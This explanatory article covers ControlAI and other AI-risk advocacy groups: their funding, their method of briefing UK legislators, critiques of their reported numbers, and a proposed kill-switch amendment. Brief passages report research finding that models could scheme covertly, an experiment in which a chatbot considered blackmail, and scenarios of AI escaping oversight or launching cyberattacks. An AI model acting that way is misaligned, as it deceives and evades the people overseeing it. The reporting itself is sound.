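# Lobbying legislators on AI risk: ControlAI, Jaan Tallinn and the funding of policy campaigns

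## Who campaigns for laws on AI risk, and who pays them?

A small set of non-profit groups campaigns for governments to regulate, slow or prohibit the development of the most powerful AI systems. This advocacy became a distinct branch of politics in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released, and has since reached legislators in Britain, the United States, the European Union and Canada. ControlAI, founded in London, is the best documented of these groups. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), says it had fewer than 15 staff during its first full year of lobbying. Yet by July 2026, more than 125 UK lawmakers backed its campaign, according to Fortune (2026).

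### The worry

Most of these groups fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most fields. Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict or explain what the trained systems will do. If a system could plan, write software and persuade people better than any human, and it pursued an aim its makers had not intended, people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. Campaigners call this loss of control, and the worst outcome they fear is human extinction. ControlAI claims on its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to contain it. Sceptics answer that such forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

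Campaigners rely on two public statements to show legislators that others share their concern. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many leading academics. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current strategy, wrote in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that he shares this statement more than any other evidence. He also complained that it was getting old and that its signatories had become less explicit since.

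The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the second statement, an open letter, in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the signatories included Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

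A chief executive can sign the 2023 sentence and go on building AI, because it names a priority but no policy. The 2025 letter, if heeded, would stop that work. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour concede in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that no organisation has since persuaded the heads of all the top AI companies to sign anything as candid as the 2023 sentence.

### Research, campaigning, lobbying and elections

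Groups concerned with AI risk do several kinds of work, and the law treats each differently. Charities usually do the research, such as testing AI systems or studying how to control them. In the US, these charities are called 501(c)(3)s, after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office.

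Public campaigning means protests, advertisements, videos and press work, and both charities and other non-profits may do it. Several AI safety groups have recently courted online creators, mostly science educators and people who already post about AI. According to Miotti, ControlAI made 14 videos in its first full year with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers combined. ControlAI also uses public campaigning to press legislators. It gives people web tools for writing to their representatives, and Miotti says they have sent over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers.

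Lobbying in the strict sense is direct contact with legislators, ministers or their staff to influence a law or decision. A US group that wants to lobby heavily normally takes the form of a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit and need not publish its donors' names, though donors get no tax deduction. A common British counterpart is the company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders but has members who promise a small fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. Many charities also use this form, but a company that is not a charity is not bound by charity law's limits on political work. ControlAI has both kinds of organisation, according to its *About Us* page.

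Election spending has its own US vehicle, the super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. It must name its donors. The AI industry moved into this field on a large scale in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

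Some organisations run two legal entities, one for charitable work and one that can lobby without limit. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a 501(c)(3), and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4). A donor to both can therefore choose how much goes to research and how much to politics.

### The money

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, makes many of his gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a process in which invited evaluators recommend grants. In the 2025 round they recommended grants totalling $34.33 million of his money, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About 86% of the round was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a tally on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was recommended $772,000 and its sister charity,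 the Center for AI Safety, $289,000, although the charity had already received an advance of $433,911. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety in December 2023, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been among the largest funders of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021.

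Miotti has pointed out that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has increased its contributions to super PACs. Its employees may come to matter more as donors. Many staff at the leading AI companies have become rich from their shares, and Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects them to start spending on policy within a year. He doubts that the field is ready, because there are few groups to give to, and a large influx of money could overextend them and provoke a backlash.

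The table sets out seven of the groups as they stood in late 2026. The dollar figures are recommendations from SFF's 2025 round.

| Group | Country | Legal form | Central demand | Known main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | UK and US | Company limited by guarantee (UK); 501(c)(4) (US) | A ban on developing superintelligence, at home and by international agreement | Donations; Tallinn is among the backers |
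| Future of Life Institute | US | 501(c)(3) | Prohibition of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Buterin |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | US | 501(c)(4) | Safety duties for developers of the largest models | Tallinn, through SFF ($772,000) |
| Encode | US | Non-profit corporation | Transparency and safety duties, largely through state law | Tallinn, through SFF ($516,000) |
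| Americans for Responsible Innovation | US | 501(c)(4) | Federal safeguards, without stripping states of their own AI laws | Not on SFF's 2025 list |
| PauseAI | Netherlands, with national branches | Non-profit foundation | An international pause in training the most powerful systems | Individual donations; not on SFF's 2025 list |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | US | 501(c)(3) | An international halt to work towards superintelligence | Tallinn, through SFF ($1,607,000) |

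The figures in the last column are the least reliable, because SFF publishes most but not all of its recommendations, and some never become grants. The sum for MIRI includes a matching pledge of $1,392,000, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. The 2025 list does not include ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute, so it does not show Tallinn's support for ControlAI. ControlAI's US body reported in the German parliament's lobby register that gifts were its main source of income from February to December 2025.

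### From transparency to a ban

Encode's demands are among the mildest. It co-sponsored SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit what they can build. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had earlier co-sponsored a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation has spent much of its effort defending the right of US states to pass such laws.

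PauseAI wants governments to agree internationally to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. It had hoped for progress at the international AI summits, and complained when France dropped "Safety" from the name of its February 2025 summit. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI want a halt or prohibition aimed specifically at superintelligence. ControlAI's Miotti rejects anything less. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September 2026 for "pacing" AI development, he replied that slowing down would not reduce the danger of extinction.

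How much a ban would forbid depends on the definition of superintelligence, and ControlAI has used more than one. Its homepage describes AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* defines the term as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which is a much higher bar.

Miotti has also described the effects of a ban differently to different audiences. He assured readers of a September 2026 opinion article on the website of the British radio station LBC that AI development for defence and economic competitiveness would continue. In their funding plan, he, Amadori and Alfour wrote that a ban would at the least slow improvements in general-purpose AI significantly, with a loss of economic and military advantages. These statements can both be true, since development could continue more slowly,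 but a legislator who had read only the article would have a more favourable picture of a ban's effects.

### How ControlAI began

Miotti set up ControlAI in October 2023, weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He had been Head of Strategy and Governance at Conjecture, an AI start-up, according to a draft Wikipedia article that was still awaiting review in April 2026. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded Conjecture in 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Conjecture announced at the time that its investors included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Investing in Conjecture does not make them donors to ControlAI.

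But the people overlap a good deal. Miotti, Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium*, a guide to the case for extinction risk from AI, in October 2024. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US Director, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Miotti has confirmed that he leads the American work from Washington.

ControlAI's first target was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's voluntary promise to add safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. ControlAI argued that such promises would let companies keep scaling up their models without real limits, and it tried to stop the Bletchley summit from endorsing them. The campaign quickly drew press attention, and the coverage that ControlAI lists for 20 to 29 October 2023 includes the Guardian, the Sun, the Daily Star and GB News. ControlAI claims to have reversed an endorsement, and notes that the summit's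 communiqué did not approve scaling policies and that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would not use the term when asked. The communiqué's wording is on record, but the claim that ControlAI influenced it rests on ControlAI's own word, and governments had other reasons to avoid endorsing a policy that the companies had written for themselves.

ControlAI's second campaign, in November and December 2023, opposed a late attempt by some governments to exempt foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run, from the EU's AI Act. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, an exemption would have left the most powerful AI unregulated and shifted liability onto the small firms that build applications on it. The final act covered these models. ControlAI writes that it "defeated" the exemption, a large claim for an organisation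 then about two months old, in a negotiation between the European Parliament and 27 governments.

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices, images or videos of real people that seem genuine. It drafted bills for Britain and the United States and assembled a coalition mostly of organisations from outside the AI-risk field. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports public support from 64 legislators in the UK's parliaments and assemblies, and a motion in the Scottish Parliament that named the group. Since then, ControlAI has continued to count public endorsements, which are easier to check than influence on a summit.

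This campaign also drew the sharpest criticism of ControlAI's early work. Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong (itself a recipient of Tallinn's money), called it misleading. He accused ControlAI of cherry-picking statistics and guessed that the campaign's real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone, and Miotti has answered similar charges with a list of public warnings about extinction that goes back to 2023. The list is evidence that ControlAI's leaders never hid their main concern, but it leaves unclear why they chose to campaign on deepfakes, for which they cited the harms of sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation. Part of Alfour's explanation is that ControlAI ran short campaigns at first "to get things going funding-wise", and raised money for sustained work on superintelligence only afterwards.

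That later work began with conventional methods, and Alfour found it hard to tell whether these had achieved anything. In November 2024 ControlAI started to brief lawmakers directly. By 2026 it had stopped campaigning on other harms from AI, and Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argued that a vague public dislike of AI could hinder a ban.

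## How does ControlAI win over members of parliament?

ControlAI wins over members of parliament mostly by requesting meetings with members it doesn't know, explaining the risk of extinction in plain terms and asking for a signature at the end. This is the British part of a wider strategy called the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), which anyone can follow independently of ControlAI. According to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners should first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead up to it. They should then inform everyone with a role in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and try to convince each of them to take a position. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* adds that a plan should address the whole problem, be open about its aims, make good use of extra resources and work through democratic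 institutions.

In Britain, ControlAI's plan has five stages. The group contacts lawmakers, briefs them and asks them to sign its campaign statement. It then encourages them to speak publicly about the issue and to act on it in parliament, for example through a debate or an amendment.

### The sales funnel

Companies use a sales funnel to track how many potential customers reach each step from first contact to purchase. If many people attend a demonstration but few buy, the sales team knows which step to fix. Miotti and colleagues copy this method. They think that work on AI risk has relied too much on exceptional people whose successes nobody can repeat on demand. A good book spreads awareness, but its authors can't publish another every week, whereas an organisation can hire more people and hold more briefings.

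The campaign statement came out of this thinking. Unlike a good conversation with a lawmaker, a public signature is something campaigners can show to the next lawmaker and staff can count. ControlAI later added a second measure, the number of public declarations. A declaration counts only if the lawmaker explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and ControlAI had briefed that lawmaker beforehand. In April 2026 the British total was 21.

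Miotti and colleagues claim that even new graduates can work on such a number without any danger of fooling themselves about progress. This seems too strong, because staff who know how many lawmakers have signed can still misjudge what the signatures are worth. Staff judged by signatures also have a reason to approach the lawmakers who are easiest to persuade, and to keep the text mild enough for them to accept. The number of declarations is a better guide to lawmakers' conviction, although ControlAI credits a briefing with whatever the lawmaker says afterwards.

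### Getting the meeting

The fullest account of the briefings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, published in May 2025 by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI. ControlAI had briefed 84 UK parliamentarians by that month, and she had briefed over 70 of them since late 2024. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She also held eight meetings with parliamentary staff only.

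At first García Martínez looked for lawmakers with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and there were few of them. Messaging lawmakers she had no connection to worked better than she had expected. She attributes this to how few staff they have. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. A free 45-minute briefing therefore has some value to them. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met knew AI only slightly, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks.

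She advises writing again when lawmakers don't reply. They receive far more messages than they can answer, so silence usually means an email arrived at a bad moment. She says nobody was ever angry with her for following up. She ends meetings by asking which colleagues might be interested. She has also got meetings by greeting lawmakers by name in the lobby.

Even so, most lawmakers never have a briefing. Miotti says ControlAI started by cold-contacting all UK lawmakers, and the group says it has briefed over 150. More than 1,600 people sit in the UK's parliaments and assemblies, so it has met about one in ten. Those who accept are presumably more curious or worried about AI than those who don't. Any success rate ControlAI reports for its briefings applies to this self-selected minority.

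### In the room

García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the lawmaker will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to prove it from scratch. She begins with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and points out the heads of the leading AI companies on the list. Some lawmakers are visibly uncomfortable at this point. She tells them she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern.

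García Martínez then explains AI using a phrase from *The Compendium*, that it is "grown, not built". She wants lawmakers to remember the phrase, because a politician who supports a campaign will have to defend it in their own words. She also cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people may understand about 3% of how AI systems work. Then she explains that companies are building agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. As an example of what might go wrong, she describes an experiment by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. It found that leading models were capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. She refers to a Times article about the experiment in meetings, and lawmakers often ask to keep the press cuttings she brings.

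She argues for regulation by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. An engineer must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and a drug company must complete trials before it can sell a medicine. She says AI developers should have to prove safety too. Anyone who disagrees must either object to the rules on bridges and drugs or explain why AI is different. She finds that lawmakers usually follow this argument, although the conversation can stray into a discussion of bridges. She supports it with a YouGov poll done in partnership with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release and 79% wanted a UK regulator for AI.

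The analogy supports testing and licensing better than it supports a ban on superintelligence, because governments allow bridges and medicines once someone has shown they are safe. To justify a ban by this analogy, a lawmaker also has to accept that nobody can currently show that superintelligence is safe. ControlAI believes this, but it is a separate and more contested claim.

García Martínez met several objections repeatedly:

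- Some lawmakers suspect that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars in order to speak out.
- Many find the technology unimpressive. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She answers with examples of worrying behaviour by AI systems, but admits that these only partly close the gap.
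- Others are defeatist, and ask how a state that could not clean up social media could possibly manage AI. For her, this is a reason to act before a technology is released.
- One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. She suggests asking in reply whether boards always work perfectly.

García Martínez's knowledge of how to persuade lawmakers comes from practice, and nobody has tested it formally. She watches when a lawmaker takes notes, tries out new arguments on staff, and keeps about 80% of the pitch fixed while she varies the rest. She never compared two pitches on similar groups. She gives most weight to whether parliamentarians sign, because they are usually too polite to criticise a briefing.

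The opening also gives a partial picture of expert opinion. Most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in April. The list of signatories shows that serious people are worried, but not how many of their colleagues disagree. In ControlAI's defence, several lawmakers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

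### What signatories agree to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It then praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it urges the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

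That is the only policy the statement asks for. It does not define superintelligence, name a bill or call for a ban. On extinction, signatories agree that eminent people have warned of the risk, which is easier than giving the warning themselves. The sentence on national security goes further, because signatories make that claim directly.

On its home page, ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence close to where it says that over 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign on extinction risk. A visitor could easily conclude that all of these lawmakers want a ban. Some may want one, but their signatures don't establish that.

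### The numbers

ControlAI reports in its plan that a pilot campaign won the support of 20 parliamentarians in less than three months. ControlAI (2025) announced more than 85 supporters on 6 November 2025, and the total passed 100 in December. On 5 May 2026 there were 125 supporters. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Miotti has since spoken of more than 130 lawmakers, but he was referring to ControlAI's campaigns in the plural, so his figure may include people outside the UK.

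These figures amount to roughly seven or eight new supporters a month throughout. Miotti argues that support compounds, because each signature makes the next lawmaker easier to persuade. If this effect were large, the monthly figure should have risen, and it has not. The success rate of the briefings does seem to have improved, from one in three in May 2025 to about one in two a year later. Perhaps support does compound, but ControlAI had by then reached most of the lawmakers who were easy to contact, or its staff were spending more time on other work.

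The May figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They count more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5%, and they attribute the 125 signatures to these meetings. But 48.5% of 160 meetings is only about 78 signatures, so some 47 people must have joined in another way. The stated rate leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten signatures to letters from constituents, which leaves around 40 without a specific explanation.

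About three ControlAI staff worked on the UK parliaments during these sixteen months, or four person-years of work. They gained 125 supporters, about 31 per person-year, or about 19 counting only those who signed after a briefing. They held only about 40 meetings per person-year, less than one a week, although two people usually attended. Much of the job evidently consists of getting the meetings and following them up.

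### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns. They chose well-known and fairly successful ones that varied in method, size and political setting. For each, they estimated how many supporters it gained, how long this took and how many staff worked on parliament. They also recorded its initial advantages, such as founders with political connections or an established organisation.

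The table gives their figures. The last column divides the number of supporters by the years and by the staff who worked on parliament.

| Campaign | What it asked for | Supporters | Time | Staff on parliament | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Signature on the campaign statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Support for the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
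| People's Pledge (2011) | Support for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Signature on open letters against net-zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | Signature on a motion for a binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Membership of a group with broad principles | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
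| Results UK (1986) | Membership of cross-party groups on development | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign (2025) | Online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | Pledge by voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Not comparable |

The paper fairly concludes that ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest of the campaigns it compares. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, slightly more than the People's Pledge, which had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Zero Hour, which the paper treats as the closest match, gained about 45 a year.

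Their claim that direct briefing produced more support per staff member than any other approach is weaker. Zero Hour would have gained more supporters per staff member than ControlAI if it had one person working on parliament, but fewer if it had two, and they don't know which it had. The result also depends on which staff are counted. ControlAI had 9 to 15 staff, some of whom did press work or built tools that helped the campaign. Counting all of them, it gained 6 to 10 supporters per employee a year, while the People's Pledge, with four to six staff, gained 15 to 22.

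Dividing by a campaign's age also favours young campaigns. ControlAI has been measured only over its first sixteen months, when a campaign can start with the people most open to it, while the Conservative Environment Network and Results UK have spent many years maintaining relationships with members they had already recruited. The paper also puts ControlAI's support at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster. But 32 of the 125 signatories sit elsewhere, and the 93 at Westminster would make up about 6.6% of that total.

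ControlAI had some advantages when it started, despite the argument that it had none. It had no political insiders, and parliament had never taken a position on superintelligence. But it had the 2023 statement, signed by the most famous people in the field, which García Martínez says is much of what persuades members. The YouGov poll also suggests that public opinion was not against ControlAI, even if few people were demanding action on extinction.

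The paper declares a conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied much of the data about itself. The paper was published openly so that others could criticise it. It lists several limitations, including that it can't separate the merits of the plan from ControlAI's skill in carrying it out, and that a signature is some way from a change in policy. ControlAI has so far had no result comparable to the Climate Change Act 2008, which followed the Big Ask, or the referendum on EU membership, to which the People's Pledge contributed.

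### Is signing costly?

The comparison is more impressive if lawmakers take a risk by signing. The authors rate ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment, the same as Zero Hour's request to back a particular bill. That rating has some merit, because ControlAI publishes signatories' names and faces, and the subject could expose them to ridicule. When the campaign began, people told García Martínez that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

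But the rest of the evidence suggests that signing is fairly easy and safe for a lawmaker. It takes a short email. The "promise" in the statement is Labour's own. The party's 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, as noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page by the British Christian charity CARE. Labour MPs who sign are therefore repeating party policy, and opposition MPs can remind the government of an unkept promise. Signing may be mildly awkward for Labour members, because the government has not produced the law and maintains that existing rules already cover AI. About half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who never face an election. The paper links career risk to support for specific legislation, and the statement contains none. "Moderate" would be a better rating.

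For most signatories, ControlAI's figures record no step beyond the signature. In April 2026 it had about 120 British supporters and had counted 21 public declarations, so at most about one in six supporters had made one. By lgonza's count, eleven MPs co-sponsored a March 2026 amendment on emergency powers over AI, on which ControlAI had advised.

### Debates in the House of Lords

Peers held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. lgonza and the co-author say ControlAI "spearheaded" the debates, while Miotti says its work led to them. Only members can bring about a debate in the Lords, so ControlAI must have contributed by persuading and advising them. A minister must respond to such debates, which puts the government's position on record but doesn't change the law. By May 2026 the Backbench Business Committee, which allots some of the Commons' time, had also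 approved a debate on advanced AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

lgonza and the co-author admit they can't rule out that peers would have debated the subject anyway, given how much the press now writes about AI. They still consider ControlAI the main cause, because parliamentarians have acknowledged extinction risk so strongly only in the UK. This is reasonable evidence, though Britain also differs from other countries in ways unrelated to ControlAI. For example, it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and its ministers have talked about loss of control. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, warned in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez quotes him in her advice on briefings.

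### Letters and videos

ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. Over 30,000 people in Britain and the US have used its tools for writing to lawmakers, according to Miotti. It also has local groups called Citizens Chapters.

Emails from constituents have had a small effect on British signatures. UK subscribers have sent over 10,000, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these led directly to between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. On its home page, ControlAI partly credits constituents' messages for lawmakers' support. The estimate puts their share at 4% to 8%, although some messages may have made a lawmaker more willing to accept a meeting. They expect the share to grow because most of the messages came after mid-2025.

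Many of the people who write letters may first hear of the issue online, where ControlAI depends on other people's audiences. The videos on its own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. One video made with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

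The reporters describe these arrangements as paid or sponsored but do not say what label viewers saw, so it is unclear how prominently the videos disclosed the payment. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, spoke openly about his paid post. He said that he takes different views of AI seriously and leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI therefore paid to reach his audience without his agreement on its central claim. It is unknown whether watching the videos changed anyone's mind.

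The Future of Life Institute has also funded 30 projects for online content about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, required participants to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Of the participants, 60% later received funding or contracts from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post about the programme. The participants' work drew an estimated 7 million views.

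Exaggeration can attract a larger audience. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told creators at a Frame event about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot had considered blackmail. The video flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper. ControlAI was not involved in that video, as far as the report shows, but a group that presents itself to lawmakers as plain and honest takes some risk when it relies on people who compete for clicks to spread its message.

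### Canada and Germany

Canada is the best evidence that the method works outside Britain. ControlAI's one employee there had no previous experience in policy. Miotti and colleagues report that this person briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and lgonza and the co-author put the total at 100 after about nine months. In the same time, ControlAI's US staff, equivalent to slightly more than one full-time employee, met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices. American legislators are evidently harder to meet in person, so results from smaller parliaments may not carry over to Congress.

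Several hearings in the Canadian Parliament followed. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti did so in March 2026. Leahy also testified to a Senate committee that April. Other witnesses who warned of extinction included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. Getting this much committee time was an achievement for such a small operation. The testimony's independence is less clear, since ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all campaign against superintelligence. Committees would learn more if they also heard from these groups' critics.

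ControlAI also asks more of Canadian lawmakers than of British ones. Its June 2026 campaign in Canada calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and over 30 lawmakers supported it. If ControlAI had briefed all of these supporters, they would make up close to a third of the lawmakers it had met, about the same as its early rate in Britain despite the stronger demand. This suggests the mild British text may have been more cautious than necessary, although a new campaign's first supporters are usually its most willing.

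The work in Germany is at an earlier stage. ControlAI had one employee there by March 2026, when Miotti reported that the group had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany together. Most of these must have been Canadian, given the separate Canadian figures. In the Bundestag lobby register, ControlAI's US body declared no lobbying expenses or lobbying staff for February to December 2025, and named only Miotti as lobbying for it. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. Its text was evidently adapted from the Canadian campaign in a hurry, because it called for Germans to be protected from superintelligence and then urged Canada to negotiate an international ban.

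## How did ControlAI come to draft a bill banning superintelligence?

ControlAI drafted the bill as a first step towards an international ban on superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel agreed to present it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wanted a law that would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain, restrict the technologies that lead up to it and start Britain negotiating a treaty. ControlAI had previously written bills against deepfakes, and its lobbying strategy begins with designing a policy.

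Sobel already wanted such a law. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published by LabourList in December 2025, he argued that Britain should make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He suggested that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, enforce the ban. He had also signed an open letter calling for an international prohibition. It is unclear whether ControlAI had influenced his view or approached him because he already held it.

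### The kill-switch amendment

Before the superintelligence bill, Sobel and ControlAI worked together on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was going through parliament. In March 2026 Sobel proposed adding a new clause, known as NC12. Amending a government bill is often a better route for a backbencher than introducing a separate one, because a government bill is very likely to become law and already has time set aside for debate.

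The clause would have let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in Britain. The minister could have done so if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The possible emergencies included hostile states or criminals misusing AI, AI systems launching cyberattacks by themselves, and a superintelligent system escaping human oversight.

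Data centre operators would have had to install equipment that made a shutdown possible and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have had to give them as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the order in the High Court. After an incident, they could have reopened only after taking measures to prevent a repeat and setting up monitoring.

ControlAI was especially interested in the clause's definition of superintelligence, which it thought could be the first in any law. The definition covers AI systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Like Sobel's later bill, the definition describes what a system can do to a country without specifying how intelligent the system must be.

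The eleven MPs who supported the amendment included Labour's John McDonnell and Dawn Butler, and the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Desmond Swayne. ControlAI openly acknowledges working with Sobel on the proposal but doesn't claim to have written the clause.

The government did not endorse NC12. Unfinished bills normally lapse when a parliamentary session ends, but the government carried the cyber bill over into the next one, and the Commons took it up again on 14 May, according to *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. The Commons almost certainly did not add the shutdown power to the bill, because peers proposed a very similar one in the Lords that September. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’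 with national security*.

This time the government rejected the idea publicly. According to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries articles by law firms, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a British kill switch against a system that runs abroad, but a weaker one to having the switch at all, since Miotti had argued for the power partly as a way to stop attackers from using data centres in Britain.

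### What counts as superintelligence

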